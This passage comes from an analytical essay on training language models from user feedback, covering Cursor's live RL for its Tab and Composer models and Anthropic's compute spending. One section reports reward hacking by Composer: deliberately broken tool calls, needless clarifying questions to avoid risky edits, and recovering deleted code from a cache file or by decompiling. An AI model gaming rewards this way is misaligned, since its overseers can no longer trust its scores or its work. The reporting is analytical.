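| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions, but on the hard ones it did clearly worse than ignoring the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. They also found that some praise came from users who had tricked a model into answering a request it should have refused. Training on that praise would reward the model for answering such requests.

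Jin and colleagues got better results by having a model revise its own answers. When a user complained, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights used the complaint to rewrite its answer, and was then trained on pairs in which the rewrite counted as better than the original. On a test that accounted for each user's past preferences, this model scored 52.0, compared with 46.3 for one trained on rewrites that didn't use the complaints. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following, the two models scored almost the same, 35.2 and 34.7. The model apparently learned more from the complaints about what particular people like than about how to answer in general.

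The rewrites also needed heavy filtering by existing reward models. Without filtering, the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. In this method, users' messages therefore supplemented ordinary reward models but couldn't replace them.

The same researchers report a gain in reasoning, with the average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is closer to general capability, but the users were simulated. They pointed out mistakes in 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, using labels from people who had checked every step. Few customers check an assistant's work that carefully. Jin and colleagues also don't report how well the model would have scored if it had rewritten the solutions without being told where the mistakes were.

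### Learning in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* avoids rewrites, judges and reward models altogether. The method relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "Yes, water is wet", and objects. The lab calculates how likely the model was to write each token of that answer, first as before and then with the user's objection added to the prompt. The difference is the training signal for token i:

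A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here π is the probability the model gives to a token, x is the conversation, o is the user's next message, and y_<i is the part of the answer before token i. If the chance of the word "water" falls from 40% to 4% after the model sees the objection, A is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the word less likely next time. If the user instead asks for 27 × 4, the two probabilities hardly differ and the model learns almost nothing. The method filters out much of the noise without anyone labelling it.

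The researchers, from ETH Zurich and MIT, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, from 14.0 to 15.5 on difficult mathematics and coding requests, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they trained it on 14,000 random conversations instead, instruction following still improved slightly, but the mathematics and coding score fell to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B got worse at mathematics and coding even with the selected conversations.

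These gains are small, but they are some of the better evidence that real users' messages can improve more than a model's style. The old answers in WildChat can't explain the gains. Those answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and training Qwen3-4B to imitate them halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9. The method doesn't itself guard against users who push a model towards unsafe behaviour, so a lab would still need a separate safety check.

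### Can the graders see the improvement?

The mixed results may partly reflect how researchers measure success. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that AI judges often miss the corrections that feedback makes possible. They had models revise answers that had drawn 1,000 real complaints, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 26% and 53%.

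They then took the cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in only 34% of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those from Qwen3-8B. A lab that used a judge like this to evaluate training on feedback could easily conclude that the feedback didn't help when it did.

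The argument is plausible, but these figures probably overstate how much the complaints help. Another AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed by checking the revision against the user's complaint, which favours revisions written in response to that complaint. On real conversations, the judge agreed only weakly with a human (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on answers the researchers had deliberately damaged. Complaints still helped on those answers, raising the repair rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

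Biased judges also can't fully explain the results of Liu and colleagues, because they used the same GPT-4 judge and grading instructions for the test where feedback helped and the test where it hurt. The 2026 experiments revised individual answers without training a model on them. They show that complaints contain information the model lacked, but a lab still has to turn that information into behaviour that helps later customers. Only about 48% of the real complaints seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model shouldn't learn to make every pasta recipe vegan.

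### When reactions are worth training on

Button presses are most useful for choosing between versions of a product meant to be pleasant to talk to. They can predict which version users will react to more warmly, and giving them a small weight in training can improve a model's tone. There is little evidence that training on them makes a model more capable, and at higher weights it made Meta AI less helpful. A lab that trains on button presses also needs other rewards strong enough to keep the model from flattering users, and a test that doesn't rely on the same button presses.

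Written replies are more promising for difficult work, especially when the user points to a mistake that someone can check, as the calendar developer did. A reply like "Make it warmer" is less useful because the lab can't tell whether other users would want the same change.

Collecting enough hearts also takes far more customers than collecting enough complaints. Meta's training set contained 100,000 hearts. At a rate of one heart per 1,000 answers, collecting them takes 100 million answers. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would need ten days, and one that gives 10,000 a day would need 27 years. The selected WildChat conversations came from a pool of roughly 670,000. At WildChat's average of about 2.5 turns per conversation, the smaller service could collect a pool of that size in less than six months. A new lab could also start with WildChat itself, since the complaints were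 useful even though they concerned another company's models.

A lab with few users can also learn more from each of them. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to track where they looked while reading answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. A lab can pay testers to allow eye tracking, which few customers would accept from a chat service.

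## Updating a coding agent several times a day

A programmer who uses an AI coding tool judges its work all day by keeping some of the code and deleting the rest, so the company behind the tool can learn a lot from each customer without asking for ratings. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the clearest account of doing this quickly. It has retrained models on customers' reactions within hours, and its reports let readers roughly compare this live training with everything else that went into the models.

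### Knowing when to suggest nothing

Cursor began with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and pressing the Tab key accepts its suggestion. In September 2025 the model was handling over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next. Cursor wanted the model to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

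0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will withhold suggestions with a lower p. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. That makes the editor less annoying, but it doesn't show that Tab got better at writing code, because the whole gain could have come from withholding bad suggestions.

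Acceptance rate can also be a poor target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to optimise for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. Windsurf, Cursor's rival, used RL to make its Tab model predict more code at a time without lowering the acceptance rate, and daily.dev reports that accepted characters rose by 25% to 75%. GitHub has also used RL on a model that suggests the next edit, but with an automated grader instead of programmers' live reactions.

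A small company could copy Cursor's method fairly easily. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab within 10 seconds. Matching Cursor's traffic would be harder. Cursor took up to two hours to release a new version of Tab and gather enough reactions for another update. Tab handled about 33 million requests in two hours, which would take a service with a thousandth of the traffic about 83 days.

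### Five hours from one version to the next

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a much larger model that reads files, edits code and runs commands. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended the method to it. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to customers who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.
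2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
3. Software turns the responses into rewards.
4. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
5. The new version goes through a set of tests, which look for any significant decline.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again.

All this takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Meta's releases of its chatbot characters came 19 to 41 days apart.

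Cursor hasn't published the exact reward, but it has explained how it judges its agent on live traffic. Heule and Katz describe two measures in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the *Keep Rate*, the share of the agent's code that is still in the customer's codebase after fixed intervals. The other uses a language model to infer from the customer's next message whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature suggests they were, while pasting in an error report suggests they weren't. The reward may well use similar signals, since Jackson and colleagues say that part of it comes from the agent's edits.

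Cursor uses real customers because they are hard to simulate. An engineer can make a good copy of the computer the agent works on, but it is much harder to imitate a person who gives a vague instruction, interrupts halfway through and then changes their mind.

### Why each update needs fresh data, and so much of it

Cursor trained Tab with a *policy gradient* method, which estimates how a small change to the weights would affect the average reward. The formula is

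∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, θ stands for the weights, s is the situation (such as the code on the screen), a is what the model does, and R is the reward. π_θ(a | s) is the model's probability of doing a in situation s. Updating the weights with this formula makes actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. E is an average over actions chosen by the model being trained, so the data has to be on-policy, meaning that it comes from that same version of the model.

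After one update, the old records describe a slightly different model. A lab can try to correct for this by giving more weight to actions the new version would take more often, but the corrections quickly become extreme for long answers. If the new version gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher, it is about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole answer (1.01^1000). A few such answers could then dominate the update. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data makes the model more likely to exaggerate a behaviour that has stopped being useful.

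Live training also needs large batches, because each customer's request normally produces only one attempt. In simulation, a lab can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The variance of success across all tasks is then 0.25, of which 0.16, or 64%, comes from differences in task difficulty. With repeated attempts, the lab can subtract each task's average and remove most of the noise that difficulty adds. With one attempt per task, success on an easy task counts as much as success on a hard one, so the lab has to average over many sessions, and needs four times as many to halve the noise.

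In Sequoia Capital's spring 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls live training "pretty inefficient" because much of the hardware sits idle while the data comes in. On the same podcast, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs inference for Cursor's training, says a step of simulated training takes 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, Cursor could complete 20 to 60 simulated steps in the time one live cycle takes. Mistakes in live training are also worse than mistakes in simulation, because they waste a customer's time and not just computing.

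A smaller company could still use on-policy data if it were willing to wait longer between updates. Suppose, for illustration, that a cycle needs two billion tokens and a session uses 50,000, so each cycle needs 40,000 sessions. A company with 1,000 developers who each ran ten sessions a day would collect that many in four days. It would get seven or eight updates a month, while Cursor could get more than 140. The smaller company could use simulated training between updates.

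### What the live test measured

Cursor used an A/B test behind Auto to check whether live training had improved Composer 1.5. The results were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Customers who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long customers wait) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and all are in the right direction. Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, starting rates or number of customers, and they don't say how many updates produced the gains. If the changes are relative and 80% of edits survived before, about 81.8% survived afterwards. According to the formula for A/B tests, detecting that rise would take about 7,700 edits per version if the edits were independent. A much smaller company than Cursor could therefore run such a test, even if it couldn't train its model as often.

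None of the three measures shows whether the code was correct. An edit can survive because nobody has noticed the bug in it, and a programmer may delete correct code after a change of plan. The first two results also have other possible explanations. Shorter waits might have put customers in a better mood, and a larger share of edits would survive if the model avoided risky ones. Cursor didn't report how many edits each version made in the test. If the reward also counts surviving edits and satisfied replies, the test partly measured how well the model had learned what it was trained on, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's use of thumbs-ups.

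More distant outcomes can be measured too. Cursor has described a study of what happened after its agent became the editor's default mode. Compared with organisations that weren't using Cursor, the rate of merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into a team's code) rose by 39%, and the share that teams later reversed didn't change significantly. But that study measured the effect of having an agent at all. A similar comparison of Composer before and after a month of live updates would be much better evidence of the value of customers' reactions.

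### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Live training also taught Composer to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to open a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward.

A simple example shows why the model learns to make broken calls. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts at it less likely. Because the probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to one, broken calls, which training never penalises, become more likely. Cursor had deliberately given Tab a score of zero for showing nothing, and it accidentally gave Composer a similar way to avoid a negative score. Cursor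 fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor noticed it.

The second trick was more subtle because a good agent does ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. But part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the reward never discouraged further questions. Cursor's monitoring showed that the agent was editing less and less often, and engineers changed the reward to stabilise the rate. Meta's hearts, by contrast, led its assistant to ask fewer questions. Neither company had intended to change how often its model asked questions.

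Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a customer will notice that the work isn't done. This is fairly convincing for code, which has to run, but less so for conversation, as ChatGPT's flattery showed. Even with code, Cursor caught the needless questions because somebody was tracking a behaviour separately from the score, not because the reward corrected itself.

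Models cheat a lot in simulated training too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which Cursor had deleted a feature from a program and the model had to write it again. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover the description of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both cases by using other agents to monitor the training.

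### How much came from the live loop?

Composer's big improvement in 2026 came mostly from other kinds of training. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages. Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used RL in simulated environments designed to match real Cursor sessions, with the same tools. The model made several attempts at each task, and the rewards depended on solution quality, style, communication and effort.

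Cursor checked the result on public tests and on CursorBench, its internal set of tasks. These tasks come from its own engineers' sessions, so a lab could build a similar set without customers. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes software that traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives a realistic task together with a solution. The median task has a description of only 390 characters, but its solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions one task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix".

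The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and with Composer 1.5. One of the other two tests covers repairs to open-source software in several programming languages, and the other covers tasks done through a computer's command line. Figures in brackets are Kimi's self-reported scores.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
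| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench and 11 to 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained 9 points over the score Cursor measured for Kimi, but less than one point over the score Kimi's developer reported. The gain was largest on CursorBench, the test most like Cursor's product, as one would expect of a specialized model. The gain on Terminal-Bench suggests the model also got better at programming in general.

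The report gives some idea of what each stage contributed. Cursor trained three versions of a smaller model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then applied the same RL to each. The versions with lower loss after pretraining earned more reward during RL. During Composer 2's RL, both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose, so RL didn't only make it more consistent at problems it could already solve. But Cursor didn't publish scores for the full-size model with one stage left out, so the published results don't show how many of the 25 points came from each stage.

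Live training isn't among the stages the report describes. Cassano explains on the podcast that Cursor first teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulation, because customers won't use a bad model and so won't give it any feedback. Dzhulgakov calls live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano hopes it will one day be a very big one. The 2.28% rise in surviving edits and the 25-point gain on CursorBench measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Still, it was the pretraining and simulated RL that turned an open model into a competitor to the leading labs' models.

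Customers may have helped with those stages indirectly. Cursor chose training tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product, which it knows from its customers. It hasn't disclosed how much of the additional pretraining data came from customers. For working environments, though, Cassano points to code on GitHub that is available to everyone.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, in much the same way, starting from the same Kimi checkpoint. But it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and made them harder as the model improved. handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the model's total training compute, a total that includes Moonshot's work on the base model. In Cursor's tests on CursorBench 3.1, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at $0.55 a task, while Anthropic's Fable 5 at maximum effort scored 72.9% at $18.02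 a task.

Independent tests produced similar results. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a combined index of coding-agent tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. Each model ran in its maker's own coding tool at a high effort setting. Most of the price saving, which matters a great deal to customers, came from specialising a model that uses few of its weights at a time.

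### Customers' sessions in a general model

Cursor's later models use customer data on a larger scale but more slowly. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, which had acquired the company by the time the model came out in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The model learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says captures how developers work with codebases and how agents use their tools. The model was also trained on difficult simulated problems that large groups of agents had built, and Cursor broadened the training data with science and engineering tasks, research papers and other knowledge work.

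This is a more direct route from customers to general capability than adjusting a finished model every five hours. But Cursor published no comparison with a version trained without the data, and many other things changed at the same time. Cursor also left Grok 4.5 out of its published CursorBench results because the training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage.

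Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* credits the next version's improvement to a longer supplemental training run, examples regenerated with Grok 4.5 and a wide range of simulated tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* adds a larger base model and a longer RL run. None of the three announcements mentions live training. Cursor may still use it, since live training runs on a model that customers already have and a launch announcement might not cover it.

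Grok 4.7 scores 46.3% on the harder CursorBench 4.0, up from 40.4% for Grok 4.6, while Cursor reports 57.8% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Cursor still trails on a test built from its own engineers' work, despite having years of customers' coding sessions. But Anthropic also has a large coding business, so the result is weak evidence of how a lab with no customers would do.

### When a task outlasts the loop

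The five-hour cycle suited the short tasks of early 2026, when customers usually reacted within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work in the background for hours at a time, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because customers would be judging finished work.

Suppose Cursor wants 100,000 judgments for an update and has 10,000 developers on the current version. It can collect them in half a day if each developer judges 20 small edits a day, but needs five days if each judges two finished features a day. Judgments of finished features are more informative, because a developer who accepts a finished calendar feature has probably run it, whereas one who keeps a single line may not have checked it yet. But the lab then has one verdict on hundreds of actions and has to work out which of them led to it. Cassano said in spring 2026 that Cursor was still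 trying to shorten the update cycle, but would eventually have to lengthen it again as the agent's tasks grew.

Composer 2.5's training partly solved the problem of credit. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake hardly affects the final score. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to behave at that step as if it had seen the hint. This resembles learning in hindsight from a user's next message, except that Cursor supplies the hint. The method makes long sessions more useful for training without requiring more customers, and it works in simulation.

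Tasks have since become much longer. In September 2026 Cursor launched Projects, which can keep track of a piece of work for months and hand parts of it to thousands of agents, according to Lindh's *Introducing Projects*. Cursor can still learn from what developers say during the work, but it may not find out whether the finished software was any good until several models later.

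## What the inference business pays for and what it uses up

A lab may wait months to learn whether its agent's work was good, but it can bill the customer for every token along the way. It also earns money from customers whose data it can't train on, such as the bank that keeps its letters private. How much this money speeds up research depends on what the lab buys with it and how many chips the lab uses to earn it. Outsiders can rarely find out either of these things. Anthropic has been a partial exception since October 2026, when it published its accounts to go public.

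### How customers came to cover the bills

In 2023 Anthropic earned $41 million (Parekh, *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, 2026) and spent $433 million on computing (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Investors paid the difference. The table shows how this changed. It combines Parekh's reading of the October prospectus with figures from the November amendment, as summarised in the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* (2026). A few entries are calculated from the totals and growth rates in these sources.

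| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $0.50 | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$2.1 billion | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

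The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the company, including research. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. That rise used no cash, and the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

Anthropic calls its revenue per dollar spent on computing "compute efficiency", as Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The name is a little misleading, because the ratio rises when more customers sign up for an existing model, even if no chip does more work. The ratio also isn't a profit margin on serving customers, because the computing costs include research.

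By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had used up only about $9.4 billion of investors' money since its founding, slightly more than it spent on computing in the first half of 2026. By then, customers were paying for nearly all its expenses, including research, and most of the investors' money was being held for larger expenses later.

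### How much of the computing goes to customers

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to research and development and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. Serving customers therefore took less than $3 billion of computing and brought in $16.3 billion.

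The business is less profitable than that comparison suggests. Nearly half of the revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*). Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and the marketplaces' cut as a marketing cost (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Anthropic also has to pay its staff. Its total research and development expense for the half-year was $9.74 billion, or about 60% of revenue, according to a chart from R&D World.

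These figures measure dollars, and a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of calculation in every use. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) notes that experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, because jobs fail, wait for each other or need debugging. Labs also use inference for research. When a researcher has Claude write training code, or a model generates attempts for RL, the chips do the same kind of work as they do for a paying customer.

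Anthropic has published a breakdown of its research computing for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work took about 6% and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The breakdown doesn't show how many chips were serving customers that week, or how much of the research was meant to improve products rather than general capability.

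Even less is known about OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimate that it spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but no comparable figure is public for 2025 or 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that close to half of the $34 billion of costs in a set of OpenAI accounts went to Microsoft. Microsoft's chips can serve research or customers, so the payments don't show how much went to each. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, but that figure also combines all uses.

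### A fleet of 100 units

As an illustration, suppose a lab runs 100 units of computing, with 60 serving customers and 40 going to research. At a 50% gross margin, half the revenue is left after the cost of serving, so customers pay the price of 120 units. Half of that covers the chips that served them, and the rest could buy 60 more units for research at the same price, before staff and other costs.

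Research would then have 100 units, as long as investors kept paying for the first 40. If customers had to pay for those too, the surplus would stretch to only 20 new ones. The result depends heavily on the margin:

| Gross margin | Units the surplus can buy | Research total if investors still pay for the first 40 | Left over if customers pay for the first 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 55 | −25 |
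| 40% | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| 50% | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| 70% | 140 | 180 | 100 |

In general, if a share s of the computing serves customers and the gross margin is m, the surplus is s × m / (1 − m). This covers the research share, 1 − s, when m is at least 1 − s. Customers therefore pay for the whole fleet once the gross margin reaches research's share of the computing, which is 40% here.

So far the example assumes that the lab can buy more chips. If it can't, the 60 units that serve customers are units it could have used for research. The lab could close its service and immediately raise research from 40 units to 100, as long as investors would pay the whole bill. So if the lab runs out of money first, the inference business can raise research from 40 units to 100, but if it runs out of chips first, the business can keep research at 40. Chips may also be available but expensive. If extra units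 cost twice as much, the surplus buys 30.

Anthropic's actual numbers for the first half of 2026 were different. On the same scale, it spent 100 units on computing, of which fewer than 33 went to serving customers. It earned about 182 units in revenue and spent about 90 on everything else, for an operating loss of about 8.

### When chips run short

Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped that 80-fold growth wouldn't continue because it was "too hard to handle" (quoted in Parekh, *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*).

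Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company reserves a minimum amount of computing for developing models and sticks to it when that makes customers harder to serve. His interview is summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, which concludes that the usage limits were his way of protecting research. That is plausible, since with a fixed minimum for research, a shortage would fall on customers. But Rao gave no number for the minimum, and customers may still have taken chips above it that research would otherwise have had.

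A company with money can buy extra computing at short notice, but it gets less for each dollar. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some donations, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices.

A lab can also use its serving chips for research when demand is low. It needs enough of them for the busiest hour, so some are free the rest of the time. In early 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek described using fewer servers for customers at night and the rest for research and training. Over one day that February, its service used 278 servers at its peak and about 227 on average, which left an average of about 18% of peak capacity free. In the fleet example, 18% of the 60 serving units would add about 11 units to research.

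This works best for jobs that can stop and restart easily, such as small experiments or generating attempts for RL. A pretraining run that uses thousands of chips together for weeks can't vacate them every morning. A service with customers on every continent also has fewer quiet hours. According to Sozai's summary of the Rao interview, also titled *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic uses its computing flexibly for model development, internal work and customers. The summary gives no figure for how much moves between them.

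Serving customers also takes staff time. The engineers who spent weeks tracing Anthropic's routing fault could have been working on the next model. Companies usually count product engineers as well as researchers under research and development in their accounts, so it is hard to say how much research a lab loses this way.

Selling access also helps rivals catch up, even as the revenue funds a lab's own research. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this came from competitors distilling Claude into their own models.

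### Paying for chips years ahead

Labs have to reserve most of their computing capacity long before they know how many customers they will have. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that a week earlier OpenAI had told its investors that its computing capacity was its advantage over Anthropic.

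By the time of the November amendment, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing, roughly half of it before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. About $70 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so without growth those payments would slightly exceed its revenue, though it has enough cash to cover them for a while.

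Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic has. Many pay by use, and Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion Anthropic has committed in seven large contracts is non-cancellable, although either side can end the deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. Kai Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. If it doesn't, Anthropic could have plenty of chips for research but too little money to pay for them.

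Sales help a lab get such contracts by making it more believable that the lab will pay. But Epoch AI's account of how labs finance computing shows that lenders wanted more than a promise to pay. For Anthropic's Google-designed chips, institutional investors lend the money upfront, while Broadcom and Google, which profit from the deal, take on part of the risk. On this evidence, Epoch AI doesn't expect financing to be the limit on the growth of frontier computing in the near future.

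Shareholders will also pay for research at a lab that sells nothing. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, two years before it released Claude, and its 2023 computing bill was more than ten times its revenue. Even in the first half of 2026, financing brought in $110.8 billion, about 28 times as much cash as the business did. Much of that money surely came because sales were growing so fast. But shareholders are buying future revenue, which they may expect even from a lab that has no customers yet.

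### Cheaper answers make training cheaper

An inference business can also directly reduce the cost of research, because RL involves a lot of inference. The model writes its many attempts at each task one token at a time, and the chips must read the weights from memory at every step. When the lab then trains on a finished attempt, it can process all the tokens at once. Denain and Wu therefore assume that chips do much less calculation per hour in RL than in pretraining.

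Suppose generating attempts takes a share g of the cost of an RL run, and engineers make inference k times cheaper. The run then costs this fraction of what it did before:

(1 − g) + g / k

If g is 80%, halving the cost of inference reduces the cost of the run to 60% of what it was, and making inference three times cheaper reduces it to 47%. The 80% is an assumption, but a threefold saving is realistic. According to Podcast Digest's summary of the Rao interview, it is normal for models to be three times cheaper to serve than the previous generation.

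A large service gives a lab a strong reason to look for such savings. If serving customers costs $3 billion in half a year, a 10% reduction saves $300 million, enough to pay many engineers. Anthropic has built its own compilers, which translate a model's calculations into instructions for each type of chip, and it works with Amazon's chip designers on future hardware. Much of this work benefits RL at no extra cost.

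Some of the work done to serve customers doesn't carry over to RL. Customers want each answer quickly, while in an RL run answers can take longer if that lowers the total cost. A chat customer would never notice tiny differences in the probabilities the software calculates, but in RL the software that generates the attempts has to calculate almost exactly the same probabilities as the software that trains on them, or the data is no longer quite on-policy.

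A lab without customers can also get cheap inference by using open-source serving software or hiring a specialist, as Cursor did when it had Fireworks AI run the inference for its training. But it would miss the improvements that big labs keep to themselves.

### What research computing buys

Extra research computing is worth more to a lab if progress depends on computing. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods, data and model designs that get more out of the same computing. According to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, counting RL, and many took considerably fewer. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the largest models, Mythos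 and Fable, may still have used more.

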